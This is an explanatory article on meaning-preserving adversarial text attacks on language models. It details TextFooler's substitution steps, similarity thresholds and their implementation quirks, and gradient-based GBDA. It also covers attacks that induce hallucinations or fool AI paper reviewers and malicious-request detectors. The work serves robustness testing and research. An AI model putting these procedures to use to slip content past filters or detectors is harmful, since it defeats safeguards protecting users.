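# Keeping the Meaning of a Text in Adversarial Attacks on Language Models: Cosine-Similarity and Isometry Constraints

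## What does it mean to change a text without changing its meaning?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes such inputs as similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but with the model's prediction changed to one the attacker wants. Researchers who work on language models usually also require the edited text to keep its meaning. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) count an edited sentence as adversarial only if it means the same as the original and the model misclassifies it. Spammers can use such sentences to get past a filter, and testers can use them to check, before the filter goes into use, whether it responds to what a message says or to incidental wording.

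*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which adding one letter changes a classifier's output. The classifier, built on the language model BERT, performs sentiment classification, which here means deciding whether a review is favourable. It labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changing "film" to "films" turned the label positive, even though the review is still plainly negative. The classifier is the target model, the model in which the attacker tries to cause an error.

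### Why text is harder than images

The idea comes from image recognition, where it is much easier to say what counts as the same input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image classifier's answer by moving every pixel value up or down by 0.007, in whichever direction increased the model's loss. That step matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. Such files already discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to so small a change. In the best-known example, the classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after the change, although the two pictures look the same to a person. An attacker on images can therefore cap the change to each pixel at some tiny amount, without checking separately that the picture still shows the same thing.

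The smallest change an attacker can make to a text is to alter one character, and a reader can see it. Morris and colleagues point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so the definition used for images, which relies on indistinguishability, does not work for text. Text also lacks an agreed measure of distance like the one for pixel values, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*.

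The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" inserts only three letters and a space but can turn praise into complaint, while a thorough rewording can replace half the characters and still ask the same question. *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for producing meaning-preserving variants of a text, therefore measures the two kinds of change separately. It uses an AI judge (a language model prompted to decide whether two texts mean the same thing) for meaning and edit distance for characters. For rewordings written by a language model, the median edit distance reached 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical, and the judge still classified them as the same question. Edit distance also helps readers interpret the judge's verdict, because "same meaning" is worth little when the text has hardly changed.

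### Four things an edit can keep

People who say that an edit "keeps the meaning" may mean that it keeps the topic, the full meaning, the correct label (the right answer to the task), or the naturalness of the text. An edit can easily keep one of these and lose another.

Two sentences can share a topic but contradict each other, as "The soundtrack is good" and "The soundtrack is not good" do. Michel and colleagues give the example of "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial", a pair that would pass as a valid attack if nobody checked the meaning. They propose a scale from 0 to 5 for human raters, with a separate level for this case, where a 1 means that the topic is the same but the meaning is different. A 3 means that the key information is preserved but details differ. Only at 4 and 5 is the meaning essentially equal, and a 4 still allows some unnatural expressions. The distinction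 between topic and meaning matters because the automatic measures described below detect topic far more readily than negation.

An edit can also keep the full meaning and change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a task of deciding whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. "Why did he leave?" and "Wherefore did he leave?" mean the same thing but have different correct labels, so a classifier should answer differently for each. Such tasks are exceptions. In sentiment classification, translation and question answering, the same meaning normally calls for the same answer, so attackers use preserved meaning as a proxy for an unchanged label.

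The reverse case, in which an edit changes a text's meaning but not its correct label, is more common. "The acting is superb" and "The photography is superb" make different claims, but both are positive. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, based an attack on such edits, partly because they thought that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They took a paragraph about the Super Bowl and a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway. They then added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered Jeff Dean. The added sentence makes a new claim, so it changes the paragraph's meaning, but the correct answer is still Elway. Across sixteen published models, added sentences of this kind cut the average score for overlap with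 the right answer from 75% to 36%.

Jia and Liang call this kind of fault overstability, meaning that the model fails to detect a difference that matters. The classifier that failed on "films" had the opposite fault, oversensitivity to a difference that does not matter. An attack that must keep the full meaning can expose only oversensitivity, so a model could pass every such test and still confuse Jeff Dean with John Elway.

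An edit can keep a text's meaning and still sound unnatural. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps it, but a reader will suspect that somebody has tampered with the sonnet. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests both whether participants still classify the edited text correctly, which it calls validity, and whether they suspect that a computer altered it. How much the suspicion matters depends on the attacker's situation. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care so long as they can read it.

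### Measuring similarity with vectors

An attack may try thousands of edits on a single sentence, far too many for a person to read, so it needs a fast, automatic way to estimate whether the meaning has changed. The usual method is geometric and compares embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a word or a text. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one embedding, and its developers train it to place the embeddings of texts with related meanings close together. The small public encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for instance, returns 384 numbers for any sentence.

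There are two common ways to compare embeddings u and v. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line distance between the two endpoints. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

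In general these measures disagree. Doubling every entry of a vector moves its endpoint but leaves its direction alone, so the distance grows and the cosine does not change. For vectors of length 1, which many encoders produce as standard, each measure fixes the other. Expanding the square shows why:

‖u − v‖² = (u − v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The last step holds because both vectors have length 1, so their squared lengths add up to 2 and their dot product equals their cosine. A cosine of 0.9 therefore gives a squared distance of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, or a distance of about 0.447. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436) both have length 1 (up to rounding), and their dot product is 0.9. Their entries differ by 0.1 and 0.436, and the squares of these differences add up to about 0.2.

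Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, also use the identity in reverse, to convert a limit on distance into a limit on cosine. For unit vectors, a distance of at most η is equivalent to a cosine of at least 1 − η²/2. Distance is not proportional to the drop in cosine, however. A cosine of 0.99 is only 0.01 below the maximum, but it corresponds to a distance of 0.141, nearly a third of the distance at a cosine of 0.9.

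### The attack as a constrained problem

An attacker can easily change a model's answer if any edit is allowed. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" will switch a sentiment classifier's answer from positive to negative, but the new answer is correct because the text now means something different. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) found in *Elephant in the Room* that the attacks they tested often made such edits, which they described as a way to "cheat". In translation, Michel and colleagues let an attack replace any word of the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), and it replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"). An English translation containing "building" would then be faithful to its source. A large change in the output points to a fault in the model only when the input's meaning has stayed the same.

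So testers add a condition. Write x for the original text, x′ for the edited one, y for the correct answer and f for the target model. The attack then has to

find x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y, subject to cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ

where e(x) is the embedding of x, and τ is the similarity threshold, the lowest similarity at which the attack still accepts an edit. The embedding e comes from a proxy model, the sentence encoder that the attack uses to judge whether the meaning is kept. The proxy is normally distinct from the target. In the experiments of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari the target is FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, and the proxy is all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A successful attack finds a place where the two models disagree: the proxy's embedding barely moves, and the target's moves far enough to change the predicted class.

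The same template covers other tasks and conditions. Morris and colleagues state it as one yes-or-no goal plus any number of yes-or-no constraints, so a grammar check or a cap on edit distance can be added to the similarity threshold. The goal can also be something other than a wrong label. For example, an attack on a translation system might try to change every word of the output.

The formula limits how far an embedding may turn, but whether that also limits the change in meaning is an empirical question. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) are unusually explicit about this in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They reword questions so that a language model gives answers unfaithful to a passage supplied with the question. They want rewordings that pass an entailment check, in which an AI judge decides whether each version of the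 question follows from the other. Running the judge on every candidate would be impractical for attacks that generate thousands of them, so those attacks search among rewordings with a high enough cosine similarity and run the entailment check at the end.

An attack can enforce similarity in two ways. The first is a hard constraint, which rejects every edit that fails the test. In one of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues adapted, BERT proposes replacements for a word and a sentence encoder embeds each resulting question. The attack discards those below the cosine threshold, then ranks the rest by how much each is expected to help the attack succeed. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) applies two hard constraints. It tests AI reviewers of scientific papers by altering the abstract. The altered abstract must score at least 0.85 for similarity,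 and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model) must be no more than 1.2 times the original's. The similarity score is BERTScore, which compares texts word by word instead of through a single embedding, so 0.85 on this measure is not equivalent to 0.85 from a sentence encoder.

A soft constraint puts a penalty in the attack's objective, which makes a loss of similarity costly but not impossible. Another attack in the set that Sharma and colleagues tested maximises the reward

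R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

Here S_hall is the number of signs of an unfaithful answer, out of five, that a judge finds. S_eq is 1 if a second judge accepts the rewording as equivalent and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a non-equivalent rewording. With λ = 2, a rewording that changes the question and shows all five signs scores 3, while an equivalent rewording that shows two signs scores only 2. With λ above 5, the soft constraint ranks every equivalent rewording above every non-equivalent one. The paper uses a large λ for this reason.

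An attack's results need two figures, however the attack enforces similarity. The raw success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the target model err, before any separate check of meaning. The valid success rate counts only the errors where a separate check finds the meaning unchanged. Suppose a model gets 90 questions right, an attack makes it fail on 60 of them, and the check accepts 36 of those 60 edits. The raw rate is 67% and the valid rate is 40%. Sharma and colleagues report the valid rate, also counting only questions that the model first answered faithfully. On OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the better of two attacks reached 70% on a set of questions whose accompanying passages are deliberately false, so the problem is not limited to older classifiers. An AI judge decided whether the edits kept the meaning, so any errors it made affect that figure.

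A translation can be partly right, so Michel and colleagues score an attack's success by degree. They add the similarity between the original and edited source sentences to the relative drop in translation quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A sum above 1 means the attack damaged the output more than it damaged the input. On one French–English system from 2019, the sum was almost exactly 1.00 for replacing words without any constraint and 1.10 for swapping letters inside words. The similarity score in that comparison measured character overlap, which favours a misspelling over a good synonym.

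## How does a cosine threshold work when single words are replaced?

TextFooler is a good example of an attack with a hard constraint on similarity. It replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier errs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used it against BERT and older kinds of neural network. Those models are now outdated, but researchers were still running TextFooler in 2026, and later attacks have copied its way of checking meaning.

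### TextFooler step by step

The attacker needs only the target model's predictions and its confidence in each label, not access to its internals. The attack on each text has five steps.

1. Rank the words by importance. The attack deletes each word wᵢ in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label y falls: I(wᵢ) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without wᵢ). If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The attack leaves out very common words such as "the" and "when".
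2. Take synonym candidates for the most important word. These are up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, embed the text before and after the replacement with a sentence encoder, and discard the candidate if the similarity is below a threshold.
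5. Keep the best survivor. If any survivors change the predicted label, the attack picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

One negative film review read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier labelled the review positive. On film reviews of about 20 words, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words on average.

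The ranking in step 1 accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. When Jin and colleagues had the attack change the same share of words but choose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The sentence check in step 4 mostly removed odd replacements. With the check, the attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" instead of "melrose mise". Removing the check made the attack stronger, cutting accuracy to 6.2%, but lowered the average similarity to the original from 0.65 to 0.58.

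### How counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart

Step 2 works only if neighbouring word vectors belong to synonyms, and in ordinary word vectors they often do not. Developers build these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, and "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. An attack that took its candidates from that list could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive" and turn a complaint about prices into praise.

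Counter-fitting corrects finished vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos(u, v) and minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d). It disappears once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is d itself, which disappears only when the vectors point in the same direction.
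- For each word and its original neighbours, the penalty is max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages them from drifting apart.

Suppose "expensive" and "cheap" start with a cosine of 0.7, so d is 0.3. The antonym penalty is then 0.7, and the procedure reduces it by turning the two vectors away from each other. For two synonyms with the same starting cosine, the penalty is 0.3, and the procedure turns their vectors towards each other. Because of the neighbour penalty, a word's old neighbours tend to move with it, so the correction also reaches words that are not in the lists.

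Mrkšić and colleagues counter-fitted vectors for 76,427 words using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The part-of-speech filter in step 3 would remove "afford". TextFooler uses counter-fitted Paragram vectors. Even before counter-fitting, these were better than GloVe at telling similar words from merely related ones. Counter-fitting raised their correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.69 to 0.74, while the average human rater's correlation with the pooled ratings was 0.78.

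After counter-fitting, some word pairs were still much too close, such as "bride" and "groom" or "dinner" and "breakfast". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises the method for moving the two words of a pair without regard to where they end up relative to all the others. It proposes a successor, Attract-Repel, which also compares each pair with nearby words outside the pair.

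Other attacks don't use synonym vectors. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, hide a word and use BERT to predict replacements. The results read more fluently, but BERT predicts words that fit the context, whether or not they are synonyms of the original. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* that "good" and "bad" fit equally well after "the food was". In such attacks, only the sentence encoder can detect a reversal of meaning.

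### Why one word barely moves a long text

TextFooler's proxy model is the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. Both turn an English text into 512 numbers. The first uses a transformer (the kind of network behind BERT) to compute a vector for each word in its context, then adds these vectors up. The second averages the vectors of the words and word pairs and passes the average through a neural network. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the first version's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 and the second's at 0.72.

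Because both versions add up or average the words, a single word has less influence in a longer text. A simplified encoder makes the effect exact. Suppose a text's embedding is the plain average of its n word vectors, all of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. An attack now replaces k of the words with unrelated ones, whose vectors are at right angles to all the rest. The two texts still share n − k words, so the dot product of their embeddings is (n − k)/n². Each embedding has a squared length of 1/n. Therefore

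cos = ((n − k)/n²) / (1/n) = 1 − k/n

In a text of 20 words, replacing one word with an unrelated one leaves a cosine of 0.95, and replacing four leaves 0.80, so a threshold of 0.8 allows four replacements. In a text of 200 words, one replacement leaves 0.995, and the same threshold allows 40. The cosine falls by the same amount whichever words the attack replaces, so changing "superb" to "dreadful" lowers it as much as changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday".

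USE is more complicated than this, but TextFooler's results follow a similar pattern. Against BERT, the attack changed 6.1% of the words in film reviews averaging 215 words, and the average USE similarity to the original was 0.86. In news items of about 43 words, it changed 22.0% of the words, and the similarity was 0.57. The formula would give 0.94 and 0.78, so similarity fell about twice as far as the formula predicts, but still roughly in proportion to the share of words changed. In their classification tests, Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line between that share and the similarity score, with an r² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). They concluded that both are good measures of how much a text has changed. The fit also suggests that the similarity score added little to a count of replaced words.

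Testers can limit how many words an attack replaces. VinAI's *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) evaluated a defence against attacks that could change at most 10% of the words in film and business reviews and 30% in news items. Such a cap still allows many changes in long texts. The film reviews averaged 314 words, so an attack could change up to 31 words in a review of average length.

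### What a threshold of 0.84 means

A published threshold is usually a single number, but the number alone does not define the check. TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, makes the other choices visible in its code. One is the measure of similarity. TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* offers both cosine and angular similarity, which it computes from the angle θ between the two embeddings, in radians:

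angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

Cer and colleagues use the same formula and report that it works better on average than the raw cosine. The same threshold can allow quite different angles under the two measures.

| Threshold | Largest angle if read as cosine | Largest angle if read as angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 90.0° |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 36.0° |
| 0.84 | 32.9° | 28.8° |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 18.0° |

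The threshold of 0.84 that TextAttack uses for TextFooler comes from a bug in TextFooler's original code. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the original set a threshold of 0.5 but did not divide the angle θ by π. The test was therefore 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows an angle of up to half a radian, or 28.6°. TextAttack uses the correct formula and sets the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.8408, to reproduce that behaviour. The bug made the check much stricter, because with the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted embeddings at right angles to each other.

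TextFooler's threshold of 0.84 applies to angular similarity, but later sources have described it as a cosine threshold. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* describes the check as cosine similarity, although the code uses angular similarity, and VinAI gives 0.84 as a minimum cosine. An attack that applied 0.84 as a cosine threshold could rotate the embedding by up to 32.9°, about four degrees more than TextFooler allows.

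TextAttack's version of BAE mixes cosine and angular similarity in one setting. The BAE paper gives a cosine threshold of 0.8, which allows angles up to 36.9°. TextAttack converts this to 0.936 to allow for the same missing π. As an angular similarity, 0.936 would allow up to 11.5°, but TextAttack applies it as a cosine, which allows up to 20.6°. For TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words, the paper specifies a cosine of 0.8 and TextAttack applies an angular similarity of 0.8. This mismatch hardly matters, because the two measures nearly agree at that value.

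The designer of an attack must also choose which earlier text to compare the new one with. The TextAttack version of TextFooler compares each edited text with the version just before the latest replacement. The pseudocode by Jin and colleagues does the same, although their prose describes a comparison with the original text. Small changes in direction can then add up. With a limit of 28.6° per replacement, three replacements could turn the embedding almost 86° from where it started. With the simplified encoder, a 20-word text would score 0.95 at every step, so the check would let the attack replace every word.

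The library's TextFooler also compares only a window of 15 words around the changed word. In the simplified encoder, replacing one of these 15 words with an unrelated one gives a cosine of 0.933, however long the whole text is. This is above the minimum of 0.878 (an angle of 28.6°), so the replacement would still pass.

The code skips the check for texts shorter than the window and gives them a similarity of 1. In an email quoted in the code for BAE, one of that attack's authors describes nearly the same treatment of short texts and says that BAE kept most of TextFooler's specifications. If TextFooler's original code also worked this way, that would explain an odd result in Jin and colleagues' tests on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the similarity check lowered the average similarity only from 0.45 to 0.44. The sentences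 that TextFooler edited there averaged eight words, so the check would rarely have applied. Skipping short texts and comparing with the previous step may also explain how averages could be as low as 0.45 and 0.65 despite the threshold.

Even the threshold for single words is uncertain. The paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, but TextAttack uses 0.5 because an analysis of the released code and some test results suggested that value. This raises the largest permitted angle between the two word vectors from about 46° to 60°.

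### Comparing texts token by token

BERTScore is a word-by-word alternative to USE. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to grade machine translations and image captions against a reference written by a person. It splits both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

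- Recall R is the average, over the tokens of the original, of the highest cosine with any token of the edited text.
- Precision P is the same average taken over the tokens of the edited text.
- The final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

This lets the measure recognise paraphrases that share few words. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "people like foreign cars". Older measures based on shared words rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars".

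BERTScore is also an average, so one changed word lowers it less in a longer text. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the last token's best match has a similarity of 0.6, recall is 0.98. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, which helps when the attack has changed a rare word but not when it has changed "not", which is common and so gets a low weight.

Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale, because even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling a score F to (F − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacked language models that review scientific papers, shows this bunching. TextFooler's edits changed about 8% of the characters and scored 0.989, while an attack that rewrote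 sentences in another style scored 0.856 despite a modification rate above 130%.

Because of this bunching, BERTScore and USE can give the same edit very different scores. Sultana and colleagues measured a BERTScore of 0.83 and a USE cosine of 0.29 for one rewritten text message. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the message under BERTScore but reject it under USE. In their own attack, they had a language model score the similarity instead.

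### Thresholds that adapt to each word

A fixed threshold treats every word alike, although some words have many close substitutes and others have none. Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator*, propose computing a new threshold for each word from the USE scores of its candidates. Their attack, SSCAE, can use the average score, the median score or the score of the Nth-best candidate. A fourth rule is

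threshold = S_N − λ(S_1 − S_N)

where S_1 is the best candidate's score, S_N is the Nth-best and λ is a setting. Suppose the scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.74 and 0.71, with N = 3 and λ = 0.5. The threshold is 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.875, and the attack keeps the three candidates that stand out. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have kept all five. The attack also applies a lower bound of 0.7, so that a word with only poor candidates does not get a very lenient threshold.

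On Yelp business reviews, SSCAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 1.6%, while TextFooler cut it to 6.3%. SSCAE's average similarity was also higher, at 0.92 against 0.75. However, the first example in the paper changes "Great location!" to "Terrible location!", after which the classifier labels the review negative. The edit reverses the review's opening judgement, though the rest still praises the place. BERT supplies SSCAE's candidates, and the adaptive threshold ranks them by the same USE scores as a fixed threshold would, so a candidate that USE wrongly scores highly passes both. The higher average similarity is therefore weak evidence that SSCAE keeps meaning better than TextFooler.

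An attack can also use similarity to choose among successful edits. Yang and colleagues made a classifier label a business story as science and technology by replacing "New York" with either "Empire State" or "AFP". Their attack chose "Empire State" because it gave a USE similarity of 0.988, compared with 0.972 for "AFP". Both scores would pass any of the thresholds above, so those thresholds would not have distinguished the two edits.

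### What the constraints leave to search

A threshold also determines how many edited texts an attack can choose from. If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 edited texts. For 20 words with 50 candidates each, that is about 10³⁴, far too many to try. Many researchers have therefore proposed better search methods, but they often changed the constraints at the same time. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method* that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an earlier attack that used a different check, so the comparison could not show which search was better.

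Yoo and colleagues ran the same search methods, including TextFooler's method of working through the words in order of importance, under three sets of candidate replacements and constraints. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, TextFooler's method succeeded on 34% of texts when the candidates came from counter-fitted vectors and had to pass a word-level similarity threshold. It succeeded on 92% when the candidates came from HowNet, a dictionary that groups words by shared elements of meaning, and there was no word-level threshold. Both settings also required a minimum BERTScore and a matching part of speech. Another search method, particle swarm optimisation, raised the 34% only to 47% and needed about 20,000 queries per text instead of 189. The candidates and constraints affected the raw success rate far more than the search method did.

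Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tested attacks that do very little searching. They required a cosine of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, a BERTScore of at least 0.9 and the same part of speech. Morris and colleagues had chosen the word-level cosine threshold based on human judgements. The table gives results for short film reviews, with and without these constraints.

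| Attack on film reviews | Success with constraints | Queries | Success without constraints | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimisation | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 |
| Words in order of importance (by deletion) | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 |
| Random replacements, one pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 |
| Random replacements, repeated passes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 |

With repeated passes, random replacement did as well as TextFooler's search method and used half as many queries, though it could also change the same word more than once, which the other attacks could not. A clever search gained so little because few replacements are permitted. At a cosine of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 permitted neighbours, and words that have any neighbours have 2.63 on average. Almost three-quarters of words therefore have no permitted replacement, and an attack can simply try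 all the options for the rest.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark could not compare search methods meaningfully because the constraints were too strict and the target models too easy to break. The results are more useful to someone testing a classifier, because they show that even with very few replacements available, about a fifth of the reviews had one that changed the label and was easy to find.

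### Settings in use in 2025 and 2026

TextFooler is still a standard test. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) evaluates a defence with TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, both of which still take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes TextFooler in three steps: rank the words, find replacements by the cosine between word embeddings, and replace words until the prediction changes. These steps include no sentence-level check, so two tests called TextFooler may impose different constraints.

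USE is also still used, often to grade finished attacks. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for when the attacker can make few queries, reports the average USE cosine between original and edited texts. In the paper's tests against BERT, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words at an average similarity of 0.983 with the smallest query budget, and 5.4% at 0.968 with the largest. An average does not work like a threshold, because it can be high even if some edits have ruined the meaning. *PivotAttack* (2026), whose targets include the language models Qwen and Gemma, also reports similarity, along with the success rate and the share of words changed.

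Some researchers apply these measures to text very unlike ordinary prose. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and two other attacks. For BERT-Attack, it reports USE similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on two sets of requests. Cer and colleagues trained USE on Wikipedia, news, question-and-answer pages and forums, so a high score is poor evidence that an edited request would still have the same effect on a server.

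Newer attacks still use the similarity threshold, but in different ways. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses it as a stopping rule. The attack replaces one word after another, for example "hate" with "abhor", and stops when the label changes or the similarity falls below the threshold. *LBA* supplements the USE score with GPT-4o ratings of whether the edited texts are consistent and whether a reader could fully understand them.

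## How is similarity built into an objective that can be optimised?

The attacks described so far propose a replacement word, test it, and keep or discard it. An attacker who has the target model's parameters can use gradients instead. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, and Goodfellow and colleagues used one to adjust every pixel of an image at once. To change text this way while keeping its meaning, an attack needs a similarity measure that also has a gradient. It can then combine error and similarity in one objective, a single number that increases with the model's error and with similarity to the original text.

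### Why tokens block gradients

A language model splits a text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in a table. Everything the model calculates after that varies smoothly with the embeddings, so the attacker can compute a gradient for them. The gradient might show, for example, that moving the embedding of "good" slightly in a certain direction would raise the error. But the table contains no token at the new position, because there are gaps between the embeddings of tokens such as "good", "great" and "decent". Pixel brightness, by contrast, comes in steps too fine to see.

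Tokens are discrete, so an attack can't adjust them gradually. It can instead optimise the probability of choosing each token, which can change gradually, or let the embeddings move freely and then replace each one with a nearby real token.

### Optimising a probability for every token

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used token probabilities in an attack called GBDA. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, GBDA keeps a table Θ of n × V scores, and softmax turns each row into probabilities. The original token in each position starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts with 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%, respectively.

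The target model can read a blend of tokens as easily as a single one. If position i has probabilities π, its embedding is the weighted average

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

This average changes smoothly with the scores in Θ, so the gradient reaches them. However, a blend might cause an error that no single token would cause. GBDA therefore draws random samples that are close to single tokens, using a formula known as the Gumbel-softmax:

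π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

The random numbers g change which token has the highest total from draw to draw. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to that token. Suppose three tokens have totals of 2, 1.5 and 0 after the noise is added. At T = 1 their weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the result is a blend. At T = 0.1 the first token gets a weight of 0.993.

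GBDA then adjusts Θ to minimise

L(Θ) = attack loss + λ_lm × fluency penalty + λ_sim × similarity penalty

averaged over random draws. The terms are as follows.

- The attack loss is max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_k is the target model's raw score for label k and y is the correct label. It reaches zero once some wrong label leads the correct one by κ. After that, only the penalties affect the text.
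- The fluency penalty is −Σᵢ log p(token i | earlier tokens), computed by a language model. It is large when the wording is improbable.
- The similarity penalty is 1 − R, where R is the recall part of BERTScore, with extra weight for rare tokens. The same language model supplies the embeddings, so it also serves as the proxy model.

Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and chose λ_sim between 20 and 200 by testing on separate data. A 0.05 drop in BERTScore increases the total loss as much as a one-unit rise in the attack loss when λ_sim is 20, and as much as a ten-unit rise when it is 200.

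After 100 rounds of optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one that the target model gets wrong. It cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%, with an average USE cosine of 0.80 between original and edited texts, although USE was not part of the objective. For long film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 1.8% and the cosine was 0.96. The probabilities also transfer between models: when Guo and colleagues optimised them on GPT-2 and tried samples on the BERT news classifier, seeing only its predicted labels, accuracy fell to 8.8% with a USE cosine of 0.69, against 12.6% and 0.57 for TextFooler. A lower λ_sim produced more aggressive edits that transferred better.

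These are raw success rates, and some of the paper's examples change the meaning. In one, the model must judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, and GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" for pesticide levels in water to "There is varying assigned value". The model switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", which may well be the right answer for the new sentence. In another, "There isn't a fair representation" became "There isn also a fair representation", which garbles the negation. BERTScore gives common words such as "not" little weight, which may contribute to these changes.

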